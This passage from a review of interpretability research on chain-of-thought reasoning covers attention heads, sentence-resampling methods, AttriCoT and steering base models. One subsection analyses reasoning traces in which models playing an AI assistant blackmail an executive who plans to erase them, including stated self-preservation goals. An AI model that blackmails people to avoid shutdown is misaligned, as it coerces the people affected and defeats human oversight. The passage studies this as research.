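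Chen and colleagues also identified heads that attend from the formula or the question back to the words "True" and "False". In Qwen3-14B, ablating 32 of these heads reduced the probability of the correct answer, relative to the wrong one, by 0.58, while ablating 32 heads with no identified role increased it by 0.05. The difference was less clear in the other model families. Ablating random heads also made Mistral do much worse, and Llama's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever type of head was ablated.

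These analyses covered only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly in both versions. That was about 75% of pairs for the Qwen models when the facts came first, but only 35–38% for Llama and Mistral. Llama and Mistral answered about 64% of the original prompts correctly, and guessing would get about half right, so their results probably include some lucky guesses.

The division between early layers that read the statements and later layers that produce the answer therefore appears even when the model writes no steps. The change that Dutta and colleagues found at layer 16 may be how transformers ordinarily handle such prompts rather than a feature of chain-of-thought reasoning.

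Models may handle problems that need more steps differently with and without a written trace. Chen and colleagues found that late layers depended more on the original facts when problems were harder, with an average correlation of 0.45. This was especially clear on two-step problems. A model that answers directly may have to keep using the facts until the end of the forward pass, while a model with a written trace could use an intermediate result instead. No one has tested this by running the same problems with and without a trace and comparing the attention heads.

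### Traces in ordinary language

*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader range of problems, including school mathematics, sports questions and tracking coin flips. (This is a different group from the one that studied lexical task heads.) The researchers compared four-example prompts with and without worked steps, using nine datasets and six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

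They first examined which words in the traces also appeared in the prompt. Words for actions and sequence, such as "add" and "before", came more often from the examples, while numbers in mathematical problems came more often from the question. The examples seem to provide a template that the model fills with details from the question. This fits Dutta and colleagues' finding that attention at each step increased towards the same step in the worked examples.

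Yang and colleagues then counted how often traces for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, followed a template of quantities, an operation, a result and a final statement. They varied the template by using worked examples from other datasets. Across these prompts, the correlation between following the template and accuracy was 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the model. They suggest that the template improves answers by narrowing the range of likely next words. But the correlation does not show that following the template causes better answers, because examples about sport differ from examples about mathematics in many ways, any of which could affect both format and accuracy.

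Chain-of-thought prompts also increased the models' confidence in their final answers. This is almost inevitable, because after "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is", few words other than "5" are plausible, and the model only has to copy it. The result does not show that the model was more confident while working out the sum.

Finally, the researchers counted active neurons, the units inside feedforward layers. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-70B had about 790,000 active neurons per token with worked steps, roughly 4% fewer than the 820,000 or so without them. In the last third of the layers, chain-of-thought prompts reduced the count when the answer could be any number or phrase, but increased it when the model had to choose from a fixed list.

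Yang and colleagues propose that the prompts focus processing in the first case and make the model consider each option in the second. However, the two kinds of prompt led to different text, and different words activate different neurons. Without an intervention, we can't tell whether the neurons contribute to the reasoning or simply respond to the words in the trace. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is suggestive, not causal. Their problems are more realistic than those in the logic studies but don't allow the same controlled comparisons.

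### How much of this is copying?

An induction head could produce several words of the Max trace. After "Lempuses are", it would find the same words in the question and promote "tumpuses", and after "Tumpuses are", it would promote "bright". The three copying subtasks and others like them could work this way, and they need no mechanism beyond those already known from prompts with examples.

The word "tumpus" is more difficult because "lempus" follows both earlier uses of "Max is a", so literal copying gives the wrong answer. The model could combine two statements to get from Max to tumpus. More simply, it could take the word from the end of the preceding sentence, which is "tumpuses". In all six worked examples that Dutta and colleagues used, both inferences end with the category or property that ended the sentence before, so a model could learn from them to repeat that word at these points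 without using the logical relation.

This method works especially well with the fixed trace because the preceding sentence is always correct and relevant. Researchers could test for it by inserting an irrelevant statement just before "Max is a" and checking whether the same heads still lead to "tumpus". Until they do, even the inference steps in this study are weak evidence for a mechanism beyond copying.

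Cabannes and colleagues (2024) describe a mechanism more specific to step-by-step work, in small transformers trained on iterative tasks. Suppose a model must read a list of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. At each step, it needs its previous result and the next item in the list. "Iteration heads" retrieve the next item, moving along the input as the trace gets longer. An induction head finds its target by matching a repeated token, whereas an iteration head finds it by its position in the sequence. These small models were trained on little except such tasks, so the results do not show that large language models develop the same heads from ordinary text.

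Nguyen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a new mechanism in large models. When several facts and rules are available, a model can't determine the next step by copying the last word or continuing a familiar phrase. The heads they found affect which step the model chooses, and some respond to the search strategy in the examples. Patching shows that a head matters for selecting a rule, but not how it compares the candidates. Nguyen and colleagues also did not check how many of these heads are induction heads or function vector heads, which were already known. If most are, chain-of-thought answers may rely largely on known components that the model applies repeatedly as the text grows.

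Logic problems with invented categories capture fairly well how ordinary reasoning keeps track of statements and carries results forward, but researchers designed them to exclude much of the rest. In the line "3 + 2 = 5", a model can copy the 3 and the 2 from the question, but it has to choose the operation and calculate the 5, which isn't in the question. Other problems require facts from memory, which probably involves the feedforward layers that Dutta and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues set aside. Researchers could apply the same fixed-trace method to the addition line, patching feedforward layers as well as heads. If the heads that matter in the Max problem also affect the 3 and the 2, but other components produce the 5, the logic studies would explain how models copy information into a calculation but not how they carry it out.

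## Which steps of a long reasoning trace affect the answer?

The correct trace for the Max problem had five short sentences, so researchers could test its important words one at a time. A reasoning model may write more than a hundred sentences about one mathematics problem, including false starts and repeated checks. Researchers have therefore moved from studying attention heads and single tokens to studying whole sentences, and can now measure how much a given sentence changes the answer. Sentences that set out a plan or cast doubt on an earlier result tend to affect the answer more than calculations do. Only a few experiments connect these sentences to particular attention heads.

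### Why sentences, and why many traces

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten hard problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The average trace had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, which gives almost nine million pairs of tokens but only about 10,000 pairs of sentences. A sentence also tends to match one reasoning step, whereas a token is usually only part of a step and a paragraph may contain several.

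A single trace is also only one of many that the model could have written. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same question can lead to different traces and different answers. It solved each of the ten problems between 25% and 75% of the time. For a question $q$, the probability of an answer $A$ is

$$p(A \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\; p(A \mid q, c)$$

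where $c$ runs over every possible trace. A researcher who studies one trace sees one term of this sum. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that this is not enough for causal claims about a reasoning model. Nobody can list all the traces, but researchers can keep the first part of one, let the model write the rest many times, and see how often each answer comes up. This is called resampling.

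### Replacing a sentence

One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first calculated 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13 of the trace, the model proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led it to 19.

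An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to stop the model before and after the sentence and force it to answer immediately. This misses sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence proposes. Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish. They kept the first 12 sentences and had the model write a new sentence 13 and everything after it, 100 times. They also kept the first 13 sentences and had the model continue from there, again 100 times. With $S_i$ for the original sentence and $T_i$ for its replacement, they defined the sentence's counterfactual importance as

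$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $p(A_{S_i})$ is the distribution of final answers when the sentence stays, $p(A'_{S_i})$ is the distribution when the model replaces it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ removes replacements that only reword the original. The researchers detected these with a separate model that scores how similar in meaning two sentences are.

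Suppose the 100 continuations on each side give these counts, which are invented:

| | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Replacement has a different meaning | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Replacement is a rewording | 32 | 8 | 40 |

Only the first two rows count, so the importance is

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38 \text{ nats}$$

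With the rewordings included, the measure would be only 0.15, because the model often replaced the sentence with an equivalent one. If the sentence made no difference, chance would still produce a value of about 0.01 with these numbers of continuations. The measure also ignores direction, so a sentence that led the model into an error could score as highly as one that corrected an error. When the model nearly always writes the same thing at some point in the trace, few replacements pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

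### Plans matter more than calculations

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Calculations were the most common, at 33%, while plans made up 16% and expressions of uncertainty, including "Wait" and other signs of backtracking, made up 14%. Calculations appeared to matter most when the researchers forced immediate answers, but plans and expressions of uncertainty appeared to matter most when they resampled. They found the same pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

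The two results fit together if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow it. Once the model plans to convert 66666 to decimal, it will probably multiply 6 by 65,536 again if a researcher deletes the sentence containing that calculation. The calculation therefore gets a low score, even though the model could not have reached 19 by this route without it. Counterfactual importance measures where a trace could have gone differently, not which steps the answer requires.

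### Attention from later sentences

Bogdan and colleagues' second method looks for sentences that many later ones attend to. For each attention head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences at least four apart. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others, which they called "receiver heads", concentrated it on a few earlier sentences. The researchers identified receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest. Heads that scored highly on half of the problems tended to score highly on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67.

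The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, though randomly chosen heads also reached 0.45. The receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks of earlier work, and little to calculations. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives. Later sentences share attention with more predecessors, but they are also closer to the sentences that attend to them.

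The researchers then ablated receiver heads while the model solved 32 problems. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in the same layers.

| Heads ablated, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads was statistically significant, but most of the drop in accuracy was not specific to receiver heads. Removing a quarter of the model's heads lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points in the control condition, and by another 10 when the removed heads were receiver heads. In Nguyen and colleagues' logic problems, by contrast, removing about 3% of heads reduced correct steps almost to zero. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give a model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads.

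### Total and direct effects

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences. If a plan leads to a calculation and the calculation leads to the answer, resampling counts that whole path as an effect of the plan. The plan's direct effect on the answer might be zero, because the model can use the result of the calculation without attending to the plan.

The third method is meant to measure direct effects. The researchers left the text of the trace unchanged but prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. They then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. As in patching with a fixed trace, the model can't generate different text after the intervention. The effect is direct only in the sense that it doesn't pass through changes in the text, because blocking a sentence also changes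 the activations of the sentences in between, and those changes can affect later tokens. The researchers acknowledge that blocking may also put the model in an unfamiliar state.

In the binary problem, this method linked the sentences in which the model corrected itself. The first sentence to cast doubt on the answer 20 affected the one about the conflicting result of 19, which in turn affected the question of why the two answers differed. Bogdan and colleagues describe this as a tentative sentence-level circuit, based on one trace.

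The three methods agreed only weakly. Resampling had a rank correlation of 0.22 with attention from receiver heads and 0.20 with blocking, and the correlation between those two methods was 0.19. The correlation between blocking and resampling was higher, at 0.34, for sentences fewer than five apart, where total and direct effects should be more alike. The researchers consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure different things. The correlations were positive in nearly all of the 20 traces, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, so attention scores, though they take less compute, cannot replace resampling for judging whether one particular sentence mattered.

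### When a deleted idea returns

If a researcher deletes a sentence from a reasoning trace, the model may express the same idea later. The answer then stays the same, and the deleted sentence looks unimportant even if the idea was essential. This resembles self-repair, except that the model restores the missing information by writing it again.

Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. A model plays an AI assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will erase the assistant within minutes. The researchers collected 20 traces from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and resampled 100 times at each sentence.

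To measure what they call resilience, they replaced a sentence and searched the new continuation for a sentence with a similar meaning. If they found one, they resampled again from that point, and they repeated this until the idea stayed away. The number of rounds is the idea's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appeared anywhere later in the trace:

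$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The original measure gave similar scores to all kinds of sentences, while the new one scored plans higher, such as emailing Kyle to threaten exposure. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. Inserting such statements into traces also had almost no effect on blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements do not meaningfully drive the blackmail, but acknowledge that a model might have such a goal without expressing it in the trace.

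The high score for plans comes partly from how the measure is defined. If a sentence proposes threatening Kyle, a continuation with nothing similar is unlikely to end in blackmail, because the model has never formed the plan. More generally, continuations in which an idea never returns may also differ from the others in ways that affect the answer. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because the definition allows for a model that blackmails Kyle without writing about survival.

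### Why edited text can mislead

Earlier researchers often tested a trace by inserting sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting sentences the model could plausibly have written at that point. They had the model generate many candidate next sentences and kept those with the desired meaning, such as doubt or concern about ethics. They also tried sentences from the same model's other traces and other models' traces.

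In the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing, the three kinds of foreign sentence had little effect on the model's final action. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" might do nothing because the model continues as if the sentence weren't there, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence on the model.

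The researchers also classified the text immediately after each insertion and repeated the test on mathematics problems. The table omits cases in which the model's text acknowledged the inserted sentence but continued with its earlier plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
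| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From the same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less often than the other kinds, but they changed its immediate plan only slightly more often. Resampling therefore has a much clearer advantage in the final behaviour than in the next few words. In mathematics, the model responded most often to handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

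Resampled sentences may work better because they fit the situation more closely, for instance by dismissing a specific scheme as speculative, and not just because they are more probable. The researchers had an agent choose sentences with access to the probabilities the model assigned them, and the chosen sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. Whatever the reason, an edit that fails to change a decision is weak evidence that the idea played no part in it.

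### Spreading the samples over many traces

Macar and colleagues also used a design that needs far fewer continuations per sentence. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, resampled only once from the start of each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Averaging over a large group can give a reliable estimate, even though a single continuation reveals little about its sentence.

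In all eight résumés, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate increased the chance of a yes, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. In one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual reduced it by 6. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already settled the matter. A simple correlation would have made it look like the most important sentence in the trace. (The same researchers also used resampling to study hints that a model follows without mentioning them.)

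### One trace at a time: AttriCoT

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes AttriCoT, a method for finding what led to a particular sentence in a single trace. It deletes parts of the question or the trace and measures how probable the remaining sentences still are, so the model doesn't have to generate any new text.

The method models each sentence with a structural equation, which expresses one variable in terms of its possible causes. Let $x_s$ be the parts of the question and $y_t$ the sentences of the trace. The equation for sentence $t$ is

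$$\log P(y_t) = \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t$$

The left side is the log probability of the sentence, averaged over its tokens. Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that part of the text is present and 0 if it is missing. The term $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ stands for influences outside the model. The weight $\beta_{\tau,t}$ measures how much sentence $\tau$ contributes to sentence $t$.

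By default, AttriCoT estimates the weights by leave-one-out, deleting one part at a time and running the model on what remains. In an invented example, a sentence's average log probability is −0.4 with the full text and −1.9 without sentence 13, so the weight of sentence 13 is 1.5. This means each token was, on average, about 4.5 times as probable with sentence 13 present. Fitting the equation gives the same result as this subtraction when there is one deletion per part and no penalty on large weights.

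A linear equation handles redundancy badly. The trace about binary digits states twice that 66666 is 419,430 in decimal. Deleting either statement leaves the other, so both could get a weight near zero. The equation would then predict that deleting both does little harm, which is probably false. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that adds deletions of random pairs of sentences. This doubled the number of runs and usually improved the results slightly, but the equation still has no term for how two sentences interact.

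The researchers tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five datasets that covered school and competition mathematics, expert science questions, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each sentence, they ranked the earlier parts by weight, deleted up to 20% of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the sentence's probability fell. A larger fall means a better ranking. AttriCoT did better than the blocking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. For the Llama-based model on school mathematics, for example, it scored 231 against 196. The exception was a near tie on the logic puzzles, where the two methods were close for every model.

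This test suits AttriCoT because the method estimates how deletions affect probability, and the test consists of more deletions. The blocking method was designed to detect any shift in the model's predictions, including shifts that leave the written sentence just as likely. Wei and colleagues also did not compare AttriCoT with resampling, which measures something different. They did ask each model to rank the parts of its own trace on the school mathematics problems. Even with the better of two prompts, these rankings scored only about 40% to 54% as high as AttriCoT's, so the models were poor at identifying what their own sentences depended on.

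### Heads that read the earlier reasoning

None of these methods identifies how a head uses an earlier step. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) comes closer by choosing a task in which important decisions are single tokens. Qwen3-14B read a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasoned in writing, and named the codes that applied. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time. The "N" selects a broad clinical area, and later characters narrow it down. If the trace has already mentioned N18.1, the final "9" distinguishes N18.9 from it.

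At each of these tokens, Saha Roy measured how strongly the model preferred the character it wrote over the alternatives. For each kind of decision, he then ablated the eight most important of the model's 1,600 heads. This removed 62% of the preference for the first letter, 78% for later characters and 63% for the character that separated two similar codes. Ablating eight random heads removed almost none. Copying the eight heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 67%, 48% and 69% of the original preference, respectively. The same eight heads worked for every patient, which is a stronger result than finding a separate circuit for each prompt.

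Some of these heads, including head 38 in layer 39, put 73% to 84% of their attention on the earlier reasoning when the model wrote a code's first letter. Head 11 in layer 30 mattered mainly for distinguishing similar codes. It put 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code, compared with 2% for random heads. Preventing it from attending to those mentions removed its entire effect on the decision, while blocking comparable text elsewhere removed none of it. Head 11 appears to do something other than literal copying, because it helps the model write "9" after "N18.", whereas an induction head that copied literally would promote the "1" that followed "N18." the first time.

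However, the model may not compare the two codes. When Saha Roy replaced the earlier mention with filler or with a different code, the model's preference weakened, but he found no difference between the two replacements, so the edits may only have disrupted the trace. In a sample he checked, the earlier code was a rejected alternative in only 35% of cases, and most of the others were items in a list.

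Saha Roy also interrupted the trace and made the model name a code early. For 36% of first letters, the model could already give the right letter during the preceding reasoning, typically seven tokens in advance. These early answers depended on a different set of heads, in the middle layers. Ablating those heads while leaving the written continuation in place harmed the later choice of letter much less than it had harmed the forced early answer. A model's answer when interrupted is therefore a poor guide to what it will rely on when it continues, as the binary problem also suggests.

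The experiment covers one task, and the model did it badly. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong codes, was 0.17 out of 1. Saha Roy blocked what was read by only three individual heads. A second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed a similar structure with different heads.

### Costs, and whether a cause is a mechanism

The methods require very different amounts of compute. The estimates below are for one trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. They assume that the average continuation is half as long as the trace, and they are not from the papers.

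| Method | What it measures | Approximate work |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from later sentences | Where heads attend | One pass over the trace |
| Blocking attention | Direct effects with the text fixed | 144 passes, or 0.6 million tokens |
| AttriCoT, leave-one-out | Effects of deletion on the existing text | 144 passes, plus one for each part of the question |
| Resampling 100 times per sentence | Total effect on the answer | 14,400 continuations, or 30 million tokens |

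The real gap is wider than the difference in token counts, because a model can process existing text in parallel but must generate new text one token at a time. Measuring resilience takes still more computation, since it repeats the resampling. Macar and colleagues consider their approach better suited to analysis after the fact than to monitoring a model as it runs. But it is the only method in the table that shows how the answer would have changed if the model had reasoned differently.

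Resampling and AttriCoT do not meet both of the conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a mechanistic analysis. They support causal claims, but without examining the network's internals. They can show that a plan to convert to decimal changed the answer, but not how the model arrived at that plan or how later layers carried it out. Blocking attention intervenes inside the model, but in every head at once, so it cannot distinguish the component that uses a sentence from those that only have access to it. A map of which sentences influence which others also describes a single trace and may not predict the next one. Saha Roy's experiment meets both conditions, but it explains how the model chooses a character, not how it chooses a plan.

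Researchers can still use resampling to find where to look for a mechanism. In the binary problem, three of the alternatives to sentence 13 began "Let me try converting the". Two continued with "number" and led to the correct answer, while one continued with "first few digits" and led to a wrong one. The choice between "number" and "first" is a single token, so researchers could ablate heads at that point, let the model finish the trace many times, and check whether both the plan and the final answer change.

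## What does training for reasoning change inside a model?

A reasoning model that has gone wrong often writes "Wait" and tries another method, while a base model is more likely to continue with the same one. Training for reasoning may have added a mechanism for backtracking, or it may only have taught the model when to use one it already had. Experiments that steer base models favour the second explanation for models trained by reinforcement learning, but not for models trained on another model's reasoning traces. The steered base models also need a lot of help from the reasoning model.

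### Comparing a model before and after training

Training for reasoning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so researchers can run the base model and its reasoning version on the same text, compare the heads each one uses, or move a vector from one to the other. They can also keep the base model's weights fixed and use steering vectors to try to make it solve problems as well as the reasoning model does. If that works, the base model could already carry out the necessary steps. If it fails, the base model may lack the mechanism, or the vectors may be poor.

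How training for reasoning changes a model internally may depend on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training reinforces the reasoning traces that earn a reward, usually for a correct answer. This can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. In distillation, the model learns to imitate traces from a stronger reasoning model, which may contain steps the weaker model would never have written. Distillation therefore seems more likely than reinforcement learning to add new mechanisms. Much of the research uses the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are small, open models trained by distillation.

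### Steering backtracking and doubt

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first used GPT-4o to label the sentences in answers from five distilled models and five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and devoted a larger share of them to backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, and a smaller share to recalling facts. Most of the ordinary models were instruction-tuned, so this was not a clean comparison with base models.

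The researchers then built steering vectors for these four behaviours in distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. They used the difference-of-means method. For each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream over the passages that GPT-4o had labelled with it, then subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They counted the token just before each passage as part of it, since the model presumably decides there what to do next. They rescaled every vector to the length of an average activation.

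The researchers chose a layer by using gradients to estimate how much adding each vector would change the next-token predictions. The estimates peaked in the middle of the network, at layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model and layers 24 to 29 of 48 in the larger Qwen model. The researchers ignored high estimates in the earliest layers, where the vectors resembled the starting vectors of particular words.

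On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector made that behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a chart. In one example, the model had to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the vector for recalling facts added, it spent longer on the four suits and the rules for combinations before calculating.

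The experiment measured how often a behaviour occurred, not whether more backtracking led to better answers. GPT-4o labelled both the passages used to build the vectors and the steered answers, so a consistent labelling error would affect both. Because the vectors came from reasoning models, they cannot show what the base models could already do.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues instead built a backtracking vector from a base model's activations. The vector made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. This fits neither explanation neatly, because the base model evidently already contained a relevant direction, and training seems to have given it a new effect.

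### A base model with a reasoning model as its guide

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, who also produced the first set of steering vectors, built a hybrid model in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). A base model writes the answer, and a reasoning model decides when to steer it.

The researchers began by sorting reasoning steps into categories without choosing the categories in advance. Reasoning models produced about 430,000 sentences while answering 12,102 exam questions. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features, but this one had only 5 to 50, and at most three could be active for any sentence. Each feature therefore worked as a category. A language model read examples from each category and named it. About 10 to 20 categories described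 most models well, including restating the problem, performing calculations and declaring an answer.

The categories were fairly stable. When the researchers trained one autoencoder five times, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs. A person who labelled 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels agreed with them fully on eight and partly on six. But a category is a group of similar sentences and may not correspond to a single mechanism. One model's list included "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which describes the subject of the exam questions more than a way of reasoning.

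For each category, the researchers trained a vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. As the hybrid writes, the reasoning model reads the text so far, its activations determine the category, and the base model receives the corresponding vector. The measure of success is

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

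In the original paper's best result, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% on competition mathematics, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 86.4%, and the hybrid scored 84.4%. The hybrid recovered 21 of the 23 points between the two models, or 91%, while steering 12% of tokens.

The results are more mixed in a 2026 revision, which covers nine pairs of models and changes the method. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap while steering about 5–12% of tokens. For distilled models, they recovered only 11% despite steering more tokens, about 12–24%.

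One problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, generated a comment that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and correctly answered 17. The base model could evidently check and revise a result, given a suitable internal intervention.

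### What the hybrid borrows

The hybrid can't run without the reasoning model. In the revised version, the reasoning model determines where to steer, because the hybrid intervenes only where the two models predict different next tokens. It also determines the category. The vectors and a small network that sets their strength were trained on the reasoning model's traces. Just over half of the training questions came from the same collection of competition problems as one of the tests, although no problem appeared in both.

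The original version relied even more on the reasoning model. It tried several steering strengths at each token and kept the result to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. Some of the 91% may therefore have come from using the better model to select among candidate words.

This help is larger than the low share of steered tokens suggests. Steering 5–12% of a 1,000-token answer means 50 to 120 interventions. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model token by token, and attributes most of the gap to only about 8% of the tokens. These tend to come very early, when the model is choosing how to approach the problem. Steering a small share of tokens can therefore control most of the important decisions.

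The original paper's ablations on the QwQ pair help separate the effects of timing from more general effects. Besides the category vectors, that version had one general vector, trained on a random sample of traces, that captured broad features of the reasoning model's style, such as fuller explanations.

| Intervention on Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
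| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector plus category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained, or almost two thirds. The category vectors added another 7.6 points, but only about 1 point when the hybrid chose between them at random. This suggests that matching the vector to the moment matters, though the matching accounts for only about a third of the improvement. Differences of a few points also call for caution, because the same base model scored 59.4% on this test when the researchers paired it with a distilled model.

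Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors cannot contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so they must activate abilities that the base model already has. The argument is convincing about the answers, but the vectors could still supply general habits, such as writing out more working. In the paper's revised version, the base model's prompt was only "Answer the following question", while the reasoning models were also asked to reason step by step. Giving the base model the same instruction might have closed some of the gap without any vectors.

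The revised results are still good evidence that base models can carry out many of the steps that reinforcement learning makes more frequent. They show much less about how the trained model learned to choose those steps, because the trained model still chooses them in the hybrid.

### Heads that become important during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for changed components by comparing circuits before and after training. They used pairs of texts with different openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" for an ordinary one. They scored the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

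$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_k$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two texts. Each $g_k$ is the gradient of the change in the model's predictions with respect to the input of $v$, measured at one of $m$ points between the two runs. This method refines edge attribution patching, which uses the gradient at only one point. The researchers kept the highest-scoring connections and called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not the original model's.

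The term "emergent" is slightly misleading, because training adds no heads. A head counts as emergent if its connections rise above the cutoff, even if it was already fairly important. The paired texts also differ in style, so some of these heads may help the model sound like a reasoning model without helping it solve problems.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces brought many heads into the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained. With reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end. This broadly fits the hybrid results, in which distillation seemed to change more than reinforcement learning did. In a small Llama model, however, reinforcement learning brought in many more heads.

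The ablations, which zeroed about five to ten heads at a time in two distilled models, provide weaker evidence that the emergent heads matter. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and TriviaQA is a set of general knowledge questions.

| Heads zeroed | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
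| Heads only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a TriviaQA circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. The larger model solved four more problems without the emergent heads than with them. In the smaller model, the heads from the general knowledge circuit mattered far more for mathematics than the emergent heads. The table has no results for zeroing random heads, so it is hard to say how much damage zeroing any five to ten heads would do.

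In a separate test on the model with supervised fine-tuning, zeroing about ten of its emergent heads had a much larger effect, reducing most scores sharply, often almost to zero. The model therefore needed these heads, but the collapse in the TriviaQA row shows that heads with no special role in reasoning can be just as necessary.

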